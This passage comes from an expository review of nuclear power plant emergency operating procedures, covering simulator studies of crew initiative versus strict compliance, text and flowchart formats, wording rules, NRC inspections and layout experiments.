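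One of the two mistaken crews started the injection later, when the margin below boiling passed another written limit, so a rule based on a reading made up for its wrong diagnosis. The other crew had not acted by the end of the run. Its supervisor was working almost alone, because his colleagues knew the scenario and gave him only the readings.

The researchers checked 20 loss-of-feedwater runs to see whether the crew missed an instruction to change procedure, and three crews did. All three noticed the mistake within two steps, when they reached a step that required them to confirm an automatic action they knew had not occurred. Their understanding of the situation helped them correct a mistake in following the procedure.

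Around one crew in ten had serious difficulty in each scenario, but Roth and colleagues had chosen difficult events, so this rate does not apply to emergencies in general. They also had no comparison group of crews that followed every step literally, and they acknowledge that such crews might eventually have prevented core damage. Better-written procedures can also reduce the need to improvise. The first plant's version had no direct link from E-1 to the special leak procedure, but a later edition of the Westinghouse guidelines added one.

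### Initiatives in the Halden simulator

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has a full simulator of a pressurised-water plant. Massaiu reviewed three studies done there to see how often operators act on their own initiative and whether it helps. In the largest, the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 Swedish crews handled emergencies so that researchers could compare their behaviour with the predictions of human reliability analysts, who estimate how likely people are to fail.

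One of the emergencies was a broken steam generator tube. The analysts had assumed that crews would follow the procedures strictly, and this held up fairly well in the ordinary version, where the usual signs were present. In the harder version, extra faults hid the radiation signal that normally reveals the break. Nine of the 14 crews went to the tube-rupture procedure even though its written entry condition had not been met. In this version and in another scenario with misleading water-level readings, crews that used their own judgement mostly succeeded, while those that followed the text literally mostly failed, typically by taking too long.

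The masked version was based on a real event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in 1993. A tube had broken, but twice the radiation monitors were not in alarm when the crew reached the step for checking them. The crew had trained to follow procedures strictly and did not repeat the check. They eventually realised what had happened and chose to enter a function-restoration procedure, which gave them another chance to diagnose the break.

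Another Halden study, with six Swedish crews, counted every intentional action that the current procedure step had not directed. About 60 per cent of these actions helped the plant. Massaiu reports that some did harm but does not say how many, so the other 40 per cent may include actions that made no difference. Crews that took more of these actions did not perform better or worse overall, but crews that performed better had a higher share of successful ones. The researchers traced the poor decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

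The claim that strict compliance goes with poorer performance comes mainly from a study of five American crews. One scenario was a leak that the EOPs could not isolate. Massaiu lists 13 extra things a crew might do in that scenario, such as sending someone to inspect the equipment or retrying a valve. In another, the crews lost the water supply to the steam generators and had to cool the reactor by emergency injection. Long reliance on injection counts as a problem, and so does excessive cooling, which can damage the reactor vessel.

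| Crew | Extra actions in the leak (of 13) | Minutes of cooling by injection | Excessive cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 57 | No |
| 2 | 11 | 96 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 137 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 118 | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 73 | No |

The two crews that did the least beyond following the written procedures had the worst results, but the researchers had designed the scenarios so that following the procedures literally would cause trouble. The stricter crews might have done better in events that the procedures handle well. The study also had only five crews. If excessive cooling had occurred in two of them at random, there would have been a one in ten chance that it would be these two.

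Following procedures strictly may also be a result of a crew's weakness rather than its cause. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. The five crews also came from three plants with different working practices, which makes them harder to compare. The Swedish finding that the number of initiatives was unrelated to performance also counts against a simple rule that more initiative is better.

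### The numbers in risk calculations

SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, starts with a human error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress and available time. The factor for procedures is 5 if they are poor, 1 if they are nominal and 0.5 if they are symptom-oriented.

These multipliers are judgements rather than measurements. An experiment would need roughly 4,700 diagnoses with each kind of procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error probability from 0.01 to 0.005, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A single factor for the type of procedure also does not account for the difference between the two Halden tube ruptures. The procedures were the same in both, but in one the reading the crew needed was missing.

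### Strict adherence or informed use

The best argument for strict adherence is that the engineers who wrote the procedures had time to analyse the accident, while a crew under pressure can talk itself into a wrong explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island did this when they cut the emergency injection. One of them, Edward Frederick, later said that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer has not analysed beforehand. The two American crews that blamed the cooling while a valve leaked made a similar mistake. Colleagues can also check a supervisor's orders against a written procedure more easily than against a theory in his head. Supporters of this view accept that the written response may be slow, as long as it prevents core damage.

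Supporters of informed use reply that the text cannot cover everything and that even strict crews have to interpret it. Following the text literally would have kept one crew in a loop and cut off the feedwater that other crews had just restored. The official user's guide to the Westinghouse procedures calls for "some judgment" from operators who return to an earlier procedure after restoring a safety function. Massaiu adds that the guidance becomes less detailed as an accident goes on, so crews have to interpret more of it.

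Informed use, however, depends on knowledge that crews may lack. Simulator training concentrates on roughly the first hour of an accident, which procedures usually cover in the most detail. The shift technical advisor is meant to provide an independent view but, according to Massaiu, often helps the crew comply with the procedures instead. Other industries have the same debate. A book from FonCSI describes a tension between "rule-based safety", achieved through design and compliance, and "managed safety", which relies on the expertise of people on the spot.

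The evidence supports a strong presumption that crews should follow the written procedure, though they may depart from it for a stated reason. Many of the American crews already worked this way. Before closing a valve that no step mentioned, they asked whether the plant needed the system it served, whether they could reopen it, whether something else could do the same job and whether another procedure covered the action. Supervisors usually asked for their colleagues' views and a senior's approval. These checks make a departure safer, but they cannot correct a wrong diagnosis that the whole crew shares, so written limits such as the margin below boiling remain useful.

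### What a format can contribute

Neither Roth and colleagues nor Massaiu tested different formats, but the difficulties they describe suggest two improvements. Procedure writers could state the purpose of a step. For example, the question about steam generator pressure would be easier to answer if they explained that the crew was looking for a broken pipe and that deliberate cooling did not count. Writers could also include a number in a caution or make clear that the crew may use its judgement. The phrase "if conditions degrade" did neither, and crews at the two plants interpreted it differently.

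Writers can also turn a one-off check into a continuing step. Crews in the heat-exchanger version would have reached the special leak procedure if they had been told to keep looking for radiation outside the containment. At Palo Verde, the crew could have found the broken tube sooner if a standing instruction had told them to watch the radiation monitors. When one procedure sends the crew back to another, a short warning can list the recent actions they should not undo. A simple map of the routes between procedures would help a crew notice it was going in circles and see which route led to the cool-down.

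## Two-column text procedures

Pressurised-water plants in the United States traditionally write their EOPs as text, usually in two columns, while boiling-water plants tend to use flowcharts. The left column lists each action and its expected result. The right column, headed "Response Not Obtained", gives the action to take if that result does not appear. When the plant responds as expected, the crew needs to read only the left column.

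Ostrom and colleagues chose the two-column format for the research reactor in Idaho. They wanted operators to accept the new procedures, and commercial pressurised-water plants already used the layout. It also made the EOPs easy to tell apart from the reactor's other procedures, which stayed in a single column. These are sensible reasons, but neither concerns how many errors crews make.

### Reading across and down

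When a reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. An invented and much simplified procedure for the first minute might begin like this:

| Action and expected result | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the reactor has tripped. Expected: all rods at the bottom and neutron level falling. | Trip the reactor by hand. IF it does not trip, THEN go to Procedure S-1. |
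| 2. Check that the turbine has tripped. Expected: all steam stop valves closed. | Trip the turbine by hand. IF any stop valve stays open, THEN close the main steam valves. |
| 3. Check the emergency switchboards. Expected: power on at least one. | Start an emergency generator. IF neither switchboard has power, THEN go to Procedure P-1. |

The supervisor reads out step 1. If the operator reports that the rods are at the bottom and the neutron level is falling, the supervisor moves down to step 2 without reading the right column. If the rods are still up, he moves to the right column and orders a manual trip. Once the rods have fallen and the neutron level is dropping, he returns to the left column and continues with step 2. If the manual trip also fails, the crew switches to Procedure S-1 without checking the turbine.

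An operator can mistakenly fail to move to the other column when the expected result is absent. The expected result is printed next to the action, so an operator in a hurry may read it as a description of the plant rather than something to check. After a long run of normal results, an operator may also give the expected answer before looking. Step 1 has two expected results, and an operator who sees that the rods are down may not check the neutron level.

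An untrained reader may carry out both columns, since people normally read across a line. Ostrom and colleagues illustrate the format with a procedure for changing a light bulb. One step has "Remove old bulb" in the left column and, in the right column, an instruction to buy a new lamp if the bulb will not come out. A person who read across and missed the condition would remove the bulb and then buy a lamp.

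A reader is most likely to fail to return to the left column after a long contingency. The text directly below it is the contingency for the next step, so a reader who continues down the right column will start correcting faults without having checked for them. In the example above, he would trip the turbine by hand without checking whether it had already tripped. That would do little harm, but needlessly closing a valve or starting a pump could disturb a system that was working.

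Contingencies inside other contingencies are even harder to follow. For example, the right column might contain these instructions: "Start pump B. If pump B does not start, open valve 4 and start pump C. If flow is still low, close valve 6." If pump B starts but the flow is low, the reader has to decide whether the last sentence applies now or only after trying pump C. The writer can avoid this ambiguity by giving the second contingency its own numbered step or by moving the whole sequence to another procedure. A flowchart would show these routes as separate lines.

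Leaving out the further contingency creates a different problem, because the user can be left without a next step. The last step of the light-bulb procedure is to turn on the lamp and, if it stays dark, to check for power at the switch. The procedure then ends, whatever the check reveals. That hardly matters for a lamp, but an EOP writer needs to decide which instructions the crew follows next if the contingency does not work.

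Many steps need no contingency, and the Idaho team found that the right column was blank for several pages in some sequences. They changed these passages to a single column, with notes at the start and end to warn the reader. This made the procedures shorter, but the reader had to notice two changes of layout.

### Brief and detailed instructions side by side

Other two-column procedures put a brief instruction in one column and a detailed version of it in the other. An experienced operator might need only "Start pump A", while a newer colleague looks across for the name of the switch, its correct position and the reading to expect. Moving to the other column in this layout does not mean that anything has failed, so a plant that used both layouts would need to make them look different.

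*Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981) reviewed the procedures of nine nuclear plants and recommended writing procedures at two levels of detail. Some procedures for a loss of coolant had more than 100 steps, yet a typical operator seldom practised any one emergency procedure more than once a year. The same operator could therefore want the less detailed version soon after training and the more detailed one ten months later.

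Two levels of detail may also settle a disagreement about whether procedures should explain their steps. Fuchs and colleagues counted unnecessary explanation as a fault because it gets in the way of the action. But the American simulator crews had trouble with a question about steam generator pressure partly because its purpose was unclear. The writer could put the reason for a step in the detailed version, where it would not slow down a reader who already knew it.

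### Rules for wording steps

Writers are usually advised to put the condition before the action. In the control room, the supervisor reads the steps aloud, and an operator who hears "Stop pump A if the tank level is below 10 per cent" may reach for the switch before the sentence ends. The first draft of the Idaho procedures put the condition and action on one line. After operators asked for a change, the team put IF and THEN on separate lines, which made the steps easier to follow by eye.

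IF and WHEN need different meanings. IF means that the crew checks whether the condition is true now and moves on if it is not. WHEN means that the crew waits until the condition becomes true. An operator who reads WHEN as IF may move on too early and never perform the action, while one who reads IF as WHEN may wait for something that will not happen. If the crew should do other work while it waits, the writer has to include that instruction.

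A convention like this works only if crews know it. The NRC (1988) interviewed ten operations staff when it inspected Crystal River 3, a plant in Florida. The operators did not realise that WHEN marked a holding point. Almost all of those interviewed also thought that "ensure" and "verify" meant the same thing, although the plant's rules defined them differently. The inspectors asked for more training. Another remedy would be to replace such pairs with words whose ordinary meanings differ, such as "check" and "open".

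AND, OR and NOT also need fixed meanings. "If pump A and pump B are not running" could mean that both have stopped or that at least one has, and the two interpretations lead to different actions when exactly one pump is running. "If both pumps have stopped" avoids the problem. Fuchs and colleagues found that decisions that depended on several readings at once were poorly presented. Writers can list such conditions under "all of these" or "any of these", and avoid mixing AND with OR in one sentence.

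Cautions should describe a hazard and leave the action to a numbered step. Fuchs and colleagues found commands inside cautions and notes, and cautions some distance from the steps they applied to. Readers can easily miss an action in a caution because they treat the box as background information. Such an action also has no expected result or contingency. The "if conditions degrade" caution in the simulated loss of feedwater had this fault because it gave crews no step in which to decide.

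Writers should also keep cross-references to a minimum, because each one makes the crew find another page and then return to their place. If the other procedure contributes only one or two actions, the writer can repeat them, but this makes the text longer, and someone has to update every copy when the plant changes. During inspectors' walk-throughs at Crystal River, operators had to move between procedures many times. The inspectors saw no significant errors as a result, but they still thought it was a complicated way to work.

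Names and numbers in a procedure should match what the operator sees. Fuchs and colleagues found steps with no switch position or meter value, and equipment names that differed from the labels on the panels. Each operator has to choose a limit when a step gives "adequate level" instead of a value such as "level above 20 per cent".

### Rewriting a step

The following invented step breaks most of these rules:

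> Caution: Stop pump B if its inlet pressure drops.
>
> 7. Start pump B as described in Procedure 12 if tank level is adequate and pump A is not running or flow is low.

The condition comes after the action, and part of the condition has no number. The caution contains a command. The crew has to open another procedure to find out how to turn a switch, and the writer gives no instructions for what to do if the pump fails to start.

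The worst fault is the mixture of "and" and "or". One reader may think the crew always needs an adequate tank level, plus either a stopped pump A or a low flow. Another may think that low flow is enough by itself. The two readers disagree in two of the eight combinations of the three conditions, those with low flow and an inadequate tank level. In these cases, the second reader would start the pump when it might run dry.

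A clearer version takes three steps:

| Action and expected result | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| 7. Check the tank level. Expected: above 20 per cent. | Open valve 3 to connect the reserve tank. IF the level stays at 20 per cent or below, THEN go to step 12. |
| **Caution:** Running pump B without water will damage it. | |
| 8. IF pump A has stopped OR flow is below 400 gallons a minute, THEN turn the pump B switch to ON. Expected: flow of at least 400 gallons a minute. | Turn the pump C switch to ON. |
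| 9. From now on, IF pump B is running AND its inlet pressure falls below 5 pounds per square inch, THEN turn its switch to OFF. | |

The new version is longer, but the crew makes one decision at a time. If pump A is already supplying enough water, the crew skips the action in step 8, finds the expected flow and stays in the left column. The command that was in the caution is now a continuing step with a definite limit.

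To make these changes, the writer needed an engineer to supply the numbers and confirm that the tank level mattered in every case. Rewording an unclear step often reveals an unresolved technical question.

### The writer's guide

The NRC's 1982 guidelines for preparing EOPs (NUREG-0899) made this kind of wording part of a formal process. Each plant had to send the NRC a package containing its technical guidelines, a writer's guide, a training programme and a description of how it would check the procedures. The NRC asks for the same items in its review plan for new applications.

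A writer's guide is a plant's own set of rules for the format and wording of its procedures. It covers details such as the layout of a conditional step, the permitted verbs and the position of a caution. Without a guide, the same word can mean different things on different pages, because several people usually write the procedures and revise them over many years.

Ostrom and colleagues drafted their guide, then kept revising it as the procedure writers ran into cases it did not cover. The team included operators, trainers, procedure writers, reactor safety staff and human factors specialists. They learned that general examples helped little. The writers could adapt an example from their own reactor to a similar step, but struggled to apply one about unfamiliar equipment.

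The guide for EOPs also has to fit with the plant's other instructions. Crystal River's ordinary operating procedures used different layouts for notes and cautions than its EOPs did. The inspectors warned that habits from routine work might make operators worse at using the EOPs.

### Verification and validation

Verification is a check that the text is correct. Reviewers compare it with the source engineering documents, the writer's guide and the plant equipment. Validation is a check that a crew can use the procedure. For example, a step that names the correct valve but allows too little time to reach it can pass verification and fail validation.

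Ostrom and colleagues describe three ways to validate a procedure. In a table-top exercise, operators talk through the text in a meeting room, which takes few enough resources to do often. The Idaho shifts reviewed drafts this way each month. In a walk-through, operators go to the actual panels and point to each control, which can reveal a wrong label or a meter that nobody can read from the right position. In a simulator, readings change while the crew works, so timing and workload problems also appear. The Idaho team relied mainly on simulator runs and walk-throughs.

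A problem at Crystal River shows why reviewers need to imagine accident conditions. A procedure required someone to enter the auxiliary building and close a locked electrical breaker so the crew could open a valve for long-term cooling. This was possible under normal conditions, but after severe core damage, highly radioactive water flowing through pipes in the building might make the breaker inaccessible. The inspectors suggested closing the breaker before the crew started drawing contaminated water from the reactor building, and the plant agreed to change the procedure.

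At Crystal River, the person who wrote most of the procedures also did most of the control-room walk-throughs. The inspectors thought he knew the text too well to notice its faults. They recommended using other reviewers who knew the writer's guide and had a general knowledge of the plant, but who need not be licensed operators. Experts may fill in a missing word or correct a wrong label without realising it. Such reviewers are suited to finding errors in the text, but the simulator runs still need the crews who will use the procedures.

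Laarni and colleagues describe a requirement that plants revalidate a modified procedure if the change significantly alters the operators' tasks. Crystal River reviewed its procedures every two years, but its rules for this review did not require a walk-through or a simulator run.

### What the NRC's inspectors found

The NRC began auditing the new procedures in 1984 and soon found problems in how plants were preparing them. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, a history of this work, the agency at first checked whether each plant had followed the process it promised. In early 1988 it shifted to checking whether the finished procedures were technically sound and usable.

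The results of the inspections from March to October 1988 appeared the following year in NUREG-1358. Ostrom and colleagues put the number of plants at 29, while the NRC's history gives 28. The inspectors found numerous problems, and most of them came from faults in the writer's guide, the production of the procedures, the checking or the training:

- Some writer's guides were vague about certain kinds of step or had no standard for readability.
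- Some plants had written the guide after the procedures it was supposed to govern.
- Future users had contributed little to some guides.
- Staff had not always made sure that photocopies were complete and legible.
- Some plants had verified and validated their procedures badly, and others had left out these checks.

Ostrom and colleagues do not give the number of plants with each fault, so their summary cannot show which faults were common. The inspection of Crystal River in the same months gives a better idea of how serious the faults were. The inspectors listed many technical and human factors deficiencies but considered the procedures adequate for continued operation. Most of the problems were minor, but there were so many that the inspectors suspected nobody had checked the text thoroughly.

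The operators at Crystal River agreed that the procedures were basically sound but had many small flaws. In interviews they said that they could keep their place while using several procedures at once, but the inspectors saw them have difficulty with this in the walk-throughs. The many mismatched labels caused no visible confusion, because the operators knew the equipment by the names in the procedures. However, a walk-through puts operators under much less pressure than an accident would.

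Further inspections ran from October 1988 to September 1991. The NRC (1992) reported that some plants had dealt with the earlier concerns, but that most of these inspections still found technical problems with how plants developed and used their EOPs. The faults included overly complex steps, misleading logic, inconsistent terms, and excessive or incorrect transfers between procedures. Some steps called for instruments the crew did not have or equipment they could not reach. The NRC also said that faulty procedures had contributed to poor results on operators' requalification examinations. It gave no figures for this effect and imposed no new requirements.

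### How much of this advice has been tested

Inspectors can tell when a step breaks a rule, but this does not show that the rule prevents errors. When Fuchs and colleagues made their recommendations in 1981, they knew of no nuclear industry study linking particular kinds of error to operating procedures. They relied on established principles of presentation, their review of the nine plants and an earlier project on maintenance instructions for the US Air Force. In that project, Inaba found that human factors principles could reduce maintenance errors to nearly zero.

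The Air Force result is encouraging, but it covers several changes at once, including shorter sentences, controlled verbs, consistent names and a standard layout, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Maintenance workers also differ from control-room crews, who have to keep up with a plant that changes while they read.

About ten years later, Ostrom and colleagues searched the literature to write their own guide and found no single best source. Most of the advice was "good practice" that nobody had proven by experiment.

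Some of the rules need less proof than others. Working through the eight combinations in the pump example shows that the original sentence has two meanings. It would take an experiment to find out how often operators choose the wrong one, and whether a list of conditions helps them more than capital letters do, but students could take part. Whether crews forget to return from the right column is harder to test. That probably depends on training, interruptions and the length of the contingency, so a study would need experienced operators in a simulator.

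## Flowchart procedures

A flowchart shows each route through a procedure as a line, which can make nested contingencies easier to follow than in two-column text. In the 1980s, when American plants rewrote their EOPs after Three Mile Island, some replaced text with flowcharts. The NRC's staff could not judge the flowcharts properly with guidelines meant for text, so the agency commissioned the study by Barnes and colleagues, who examined flowcharts from seven plant operators.

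The algorithmic flowchart, which most people would recognise, splits a procedure into single decisions and actions joined by lines. Boiling-water plants mostly use big-picture flowcharts, which set several procedures side by side and are closer to text than algorithmic ones.

### How the diagrams work

Krohn (1983), cited by Barnes and colleagues, identified three components in the simplest flowchart: decision boxes, action boxes and the paths between them. A diamond usually contains a question, with one line leaving it for "yes" and another for "no". A rectangle contains an action, and an oval or circle marks the start or end. Two paths that separate at a decision can join again later, so the writer needs to print their shared steps only once.

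A logic tree uses the same symbols as an algorithmic flowchart, but its paths never join. If every route passes through three yes-or-no questions, the tree has eight endings, and with ten questions it has 1,024. A logic tree also cannot send the reader back to repeat a step, because the path would have to rejoin an earlier one. It therefore suits short diagnostic procedures in which the reader answers several questions to reach a single action. The Westinghouse status trees are logic trees. Pressurised-water plants also used algorithmic flowcharts for diagnosis, and the crew then moved to a text procedure.

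Ordinary flowcharts and logic trees represent a rule such as "if A and B are both true, or if C is true, do D" differently. In an ordinary flowchart, the reader starts at A and moves to B if the answer is "yes". A "no" at either A or B leads to the same box for C. In a logic tree, the writer has to draw the question about C twice and the action D three times.

Drawing a rule as a flowchart can also expose an ambiguity in it. The invented instruction in the previous section to start pump B "if tank level is adequate and pump A is not running or flow is low" had two meanings. To draw it, the writer has to decide whether a reader who finds a low flow must also check the tank level. The finished diagram has only one meaning, though it may be the wrong one.

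Two other designs use boxes without connecting lines. The Nassi-Shneiderman chart, which programmers devised, stacks the steps in order and splits the stack at each decision. A nested-box chart places substeps inside the box for the main step. Both show clearly which steps a condition governs, but Barnes and colleagues judged them unfit for emergencies. EOPs often send the crew to another procedure, and these charts have no good way to show such a jump. They are also crowded. In a nested-box chart, each new level of detail enlarges every box around it, and a large box can look important even when it is mostly empty.

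### The case for single decisions

Barnes and colleagues argue that algorithmic flowcharts should reduce errors in procedures that contain many decisions. They base this on three differences between following a line and reading a conditional sentence.

A flowchart presents one decision at a time. A written step may begin with a condition in several parts, such as "IF the pumps are available AND the pressure is low AND the valve is open". The operator has to check each part and combine the answers correctly. In a flowchart, each part has its own diamond, and the operator combines the answers by following the lines.

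With a flowchart, the operator also doesn't have to skip text. When the condition in a written step is false, he skips the action and looks for where to resume, which may be several steps further down. He could resume at the wrong line or carry out an action meant for a different case. A flowchart puts those actions on a separate path that he doesn't follow.

Finally, the reader does not have to remember earlier answers, because his position on the chart shows them. An operator who reaches the third question on a path must have given particular answers to the first two. With the written step above, he has to remember the status of the pumps while he checks the pressure. Barnes and colleagues concede that two conditions put little strain on memory, but point out that a person under stress could still misremember one.

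These differences are visible in the layout without an experiment, but whether they reduce errors depends on what causes the errors. A flowchart should help an operator who reads every instrument correctly but loses track of a long condition. It would have done little for the American simulator crews who had to say whether steam generator pressure was "stable or increasing", because that was already a single question and the difficulty was knowing what it meant. A flowchart also allows a different error, in which the reader answers a question correctly but follows the wrong line out of the diamond.

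### Restarting the coolant pumps

The coolant pumps drive water through the reactor core and around the loops that connect it to the steam generators. If they have stopped during an accident, the crew may want to restart them. First the water has to be far enough below its boiling point, since a pump built for water works badly when it draws in steam. Barnes and colleagues use this decision to compare the two formats. In plain words, the written step is:

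> IF the margin below boiling is adequate AND the coolant pumps are available, THEN start one pump in each loop.

The flowchart version has a box for each part:

| Box | Contents | Where the lines lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the margin below boiling adequate? | Yes: box 2. No: box 4. |
| 2 | Are the coolant pumps available? | Yes: box 3. No: box 4. |
| 3 | Start one pump in each loop. | Box 4 |
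| 4 | The next step in the procedure | Onwards |

Suppose the margin is too small when the crew reaches box 1. They answer "no" and go to box 4, skipping the question about the pumps. Five minutes later the margin recovers. The pumps are available, so both conditions for starting them are now met, but the crew has already passed that step and will leave the pumps off if they follow the chart literally. Barnes and colleagues expect that an experienced operator would keep watching the margin and avoid this mistake, but he would then be using his own knowledge to make up for a fault in the procedure.

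Reversing the questions does not solve the problem. A crew with working pumps would then answer "yes" about the pumps and "no" about the margin, and would still have passed the step for starting the pumps when the margin recovered. In either order, the crew starts the pumps only if each condition is true when they read its box, but the correct criterion is that both conditions are true at the same time.

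The same gap can produce the opposite error. Suppose the margin is adequate at box 1, but the crew takes three minutes to find out whether the pumps have power, and the margin shrinks in the meantime. The answer at box 2 is "yes", so the chart leads the crew to start the pumps without checking the margin again, although the water is now too close to boiling.

The written step keeps both conditions in one sentence, and the word AND imposes an order less strongly than an arrow does. The supervisor can ask about the pumps first, or return to the margin after hearing about them. The sentence also gives the purpose of both checks, which is to decide whether to start a pump.

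This protection is partial because IF applies only to the present moment. A crew that reads the sentence while the margin is too small will also move on, and may miss the recovery five minutes later. The text helps most when a reading changes while the crew is still working on the step. To cover later changes, the writer needs a continuing step that begins "From now on, IF".

Continuing steps are awkward to draw. The writer could repeat the two questions at several later points, but this makes the chart longer. The writer could instead draw a bracket beside all the boxes during which the instruction still applies, but this adds another symbol to a diagram that may already be complicated. The writer could also lead the "no" line back to the question, but then the crew would have to wait there instead of doing other work.

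Putting both conditions into one diamond would keep them together but bring back the compound decision that the flowchart was supposed to remove. Barnes and colleagues expect errors to be more likely when such a box contains more conditions or mixes AND with OR.

### Reasons and details that do not fit in the boxes

Dividing a decision into separate boxes can hide the reason for an action. An operator who arrives at "Start one pump in each loop" has just answered a question about whether the pumps are available. A new operator might think their availability is the only reason to start them. He could look back two boxes and find the question about the margin, but in a full-size chart those boxes would sit in a much longer series.

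An operator who does not know why he is taking an action is less likely to notice when it is wrong. Barnes and colleagues therefore see a paradox in these charts, which may reduce decision errors but make the remaining ones harder for the crew to catch.

French experience with on-screen flowcharts supports this concern. In an early version of the computerised procedures for the N4 reactors, operators answered "yes" or "no" at each step, and the computer highlighted any answer that differed from its own. A safety assessment by Jeffroy and Charron (1997), described in a Brookhaven National Laboratory review for the NRC, found that this helped operators catch individual wrong answers but made it easy to lose the overall view. Operators sometimes reset the procedure to see how they had reached a particular step. The display contributed to the problem by splitting the procedure into pages, which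 made it hard for operators to look back along their path. The designers later resolved these difficulties, so the study is evidence of a risk in step-by-step working, not an assessment of the finished system.

Barnes and colleagues consider the lack of room for detail the most serious disadvantage of flowcharts in EOPs. Boxes and lines take up space that a text procedure can use for instructions. The writer of a text procedure can add a page, but a flowchart works best on a single sheet. If it continues on another, the reader may have to find the entry point in the middle of the new sheet. One procedure for a boiling-water reactor took two pages as an algorithmic flowchart but only one when the designer grouped the conditions.

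A text procedure also has places for detail, such as the right-hand column, the facing page or a list of substeps. A flowchart has no equivalent of the column or the facing page, and substeps can confuse operators, who learn to carry out each box as they reach it. If one box reads "Restore cooling" and the next three explain how, they may not realise that the first box is only a heading.

Writers usually shorten the instructions in a flowchart, which suits experienced operators better than new ones. A plant that adopts flowcharts therefore has to cover the missing detail in training and test whether operators have learned it.

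*Flowcharts vs. Program Design Languages* (1978) reports a similar loss of detail in software design. The experiment compared flowcharts with a program design language, a structured text notation for planning programs. Designers who used the text notation produced better designs with more procedural detail, while those who drew flowcharts abbreviated more and saved space in other ways. The result suggests that writers leave out detail when they have to fit it into boxes, although the designers were planning programs rather than writing emergency instructions.

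Flowcharts also offer little when a procedure contains few decisions. If ten actions must be done in a fixed order, the lines between the boxes show only that order, which numbering would show as well. Barnes and colleagues recommend text for procedures with few decisions.

### Experiments on layout

Much of the flowchart literature that Barnes and colleagues surveyed concerned diagrams of computer code. They cite Wright (1971) and Merrill (1980) for the view that flowcharts or similar aids suit procedures with many decisions. Four other works reported results:

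- Kammann (1975) found that people understood telephone dialling instructions better as a flowchart than as ordinary prose.
- Tuddenham (1968) used flowcharts in the classroom to teach diagnosis from X-rays and judged them superior to other formats.
- Aspinall (1976) found that nurses diagnosed diseases more accurately with decision trees.
- Mallamad, Levine and Fleishman (1980) found that a flowchart of 40 yes-or-no decisions was better than a rating scale for judging which abilities a job requires.

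These results support the claim that flowcharts can help people make decisions, but they are weaker evidence for replacing two-column text with flowcharts. Kammann compared flowcharts with prose, which EOP writers had already abandoned. Aspinall observed that nurses often remembered only some of the symptoms of a disease, so a complete written list might have helped them too. None of the four tasks involved a plant whose condition changed while people were reading.

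Desaulniers, Gillan and Rudisill (1988) compared formats more closely in two experiments with procedures on a computer screen. Subjects followed the procedures to diagnose a fault in an imaginary system. In one experiment, they used a flowchart or one of two kinds of structured text, which differed in how densely they filled the screen. Subjects were most accurate with the flowchart. Total completion times did not differ significantly, but subjects spent significantly less time carrying out the steps with the flowchart.

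This experiment is the clearest support for the argument about single decisions, because the flowchart did better than structured instructions, not ordinary paragraphs. However, the flowchart differed from the text in both wording and arrangement, so the experiment cannot show whether the boxes and lines helped or whether the same short questions would have worked as well in a list.

The other experiment varied the size of the window in which the procedure appeared. With six lines visible, subjects again worked most accurately with the flowchart. As the window grew to 12 and then 24 lines, they completed the flowchart procedures faster but much less accurately. Subjects who could see more of the chart may have read ahead and hurried. The result is harder to apply to the large paper flowcharts used in control rooms, which show many boxes at once, because the flowchart's advantage was clearest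 in the smallest window.

Five years later, DiPalo (1993) obtained a less favourable result for flowcharts in *Computer-Based Procedural Performance as a Function of Window Size and Format Type*, her master's thesis at Old Dominion University. She compared a flowchart, a menu and extended text in windows of 6 and 18 lines. Each procedure mixed direct commands with harder statements that had one IF-THEN condition inside another. Subjects completed the task most slowly with the flowchart and fastest with the menu. They took longest to decide between steps with the extended text, so longer decisions alone do not explain the flowchart's slowness.

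DiPalo had analysed her two procedures to make them equally complex, with the same number of steps, but one still took significantly longer, especially as a flowchart. Researchers who test each format with only one procedure could therefore mistake a difference between the procedures for an effect of layout. Her subjects were also more accurate with the six-line window than with the 18-line one, which agrees with the earlier finding that a larger view can lead to more mistakes.

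Lee, Hwang and Wang (2005), in *Reducing cognitive workload of a computer-based procedure system*, built an on-screen procedure system called SimCBP and connected it to a simplified model of a nuclear plant, which provided a more realistic task than a procedure alone. They tested three features, including a simplified flowchart. The results for the flowchart were mixed, and they noted that the same was true of earlier research on the format.

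*Design and evaluation of computerized operating procedures in nuclear power plants* reports a more positive outcome.

That experiment tested a system that turned an operating procedure into an on-screen flowchart and connected it to other equipment. Learning time fell and performance improved. Because the experiment evaluated the whole system, it does not show whether the flowchart alone caused these improvements.

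The style of flowchart may matter as well. In *An ergonomics study of computerized emergency operating procedures* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2008), 40 subjects carried out two simulated EOPs, one more complex than the other. One display style combined one- and two-dimensional flowcharts, and the other combined a two-dimensional flowchart with a success logic tree, a diagram that usually breaks a goal down into what must work to achieve it.

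Once subjects had become skilled, those using the display with the success logic tree made significantly more errors, although the two styles took about the same time. Greater complexity and less training also led to more errors. *Influence of step complexity and presentation style on step performance* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2009) examines individual steps rather than whole procedures. This is useful for studying flowcharts because their supposed advantage depends on how many conditions a step contains. Neither comparison of the two styles can show whether text would have worked better than both.

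Medical researchers have also studied layout. *RapidRead* describes two experiments on checklists for medical crises and notes how little research of this kind exists. The first experiment compared five styles of presentation. Staff in a medical crisis may look at a checklist for only a few seconds, skimming and skipping parts. A control-room supervisor, however, usually reads an EOP aloud and in order, so a layout that works at a glance may not be best for a nuclear crew.

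Laboratory evidence suggests that flowcharts may improve accuracy on some diagnostic tasks, but it shows no consistent improvement in speed. Most of the experiments appear to have used students and short procedures. Flowcharts should also do best on short diagnoses, which involve many questions and few actions, and leave little time for an earlier answer to become out of date.

### Working crews

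Brookhaven National Laboratory describes a study by Spurgin and colleagues (1990) in which professional operators used either paper flowcharts or a computerised system that tracked the procedures for them. The study took place at the training simulator of the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. Six crews took part in the first phase and twelve in the second, with half using each format.

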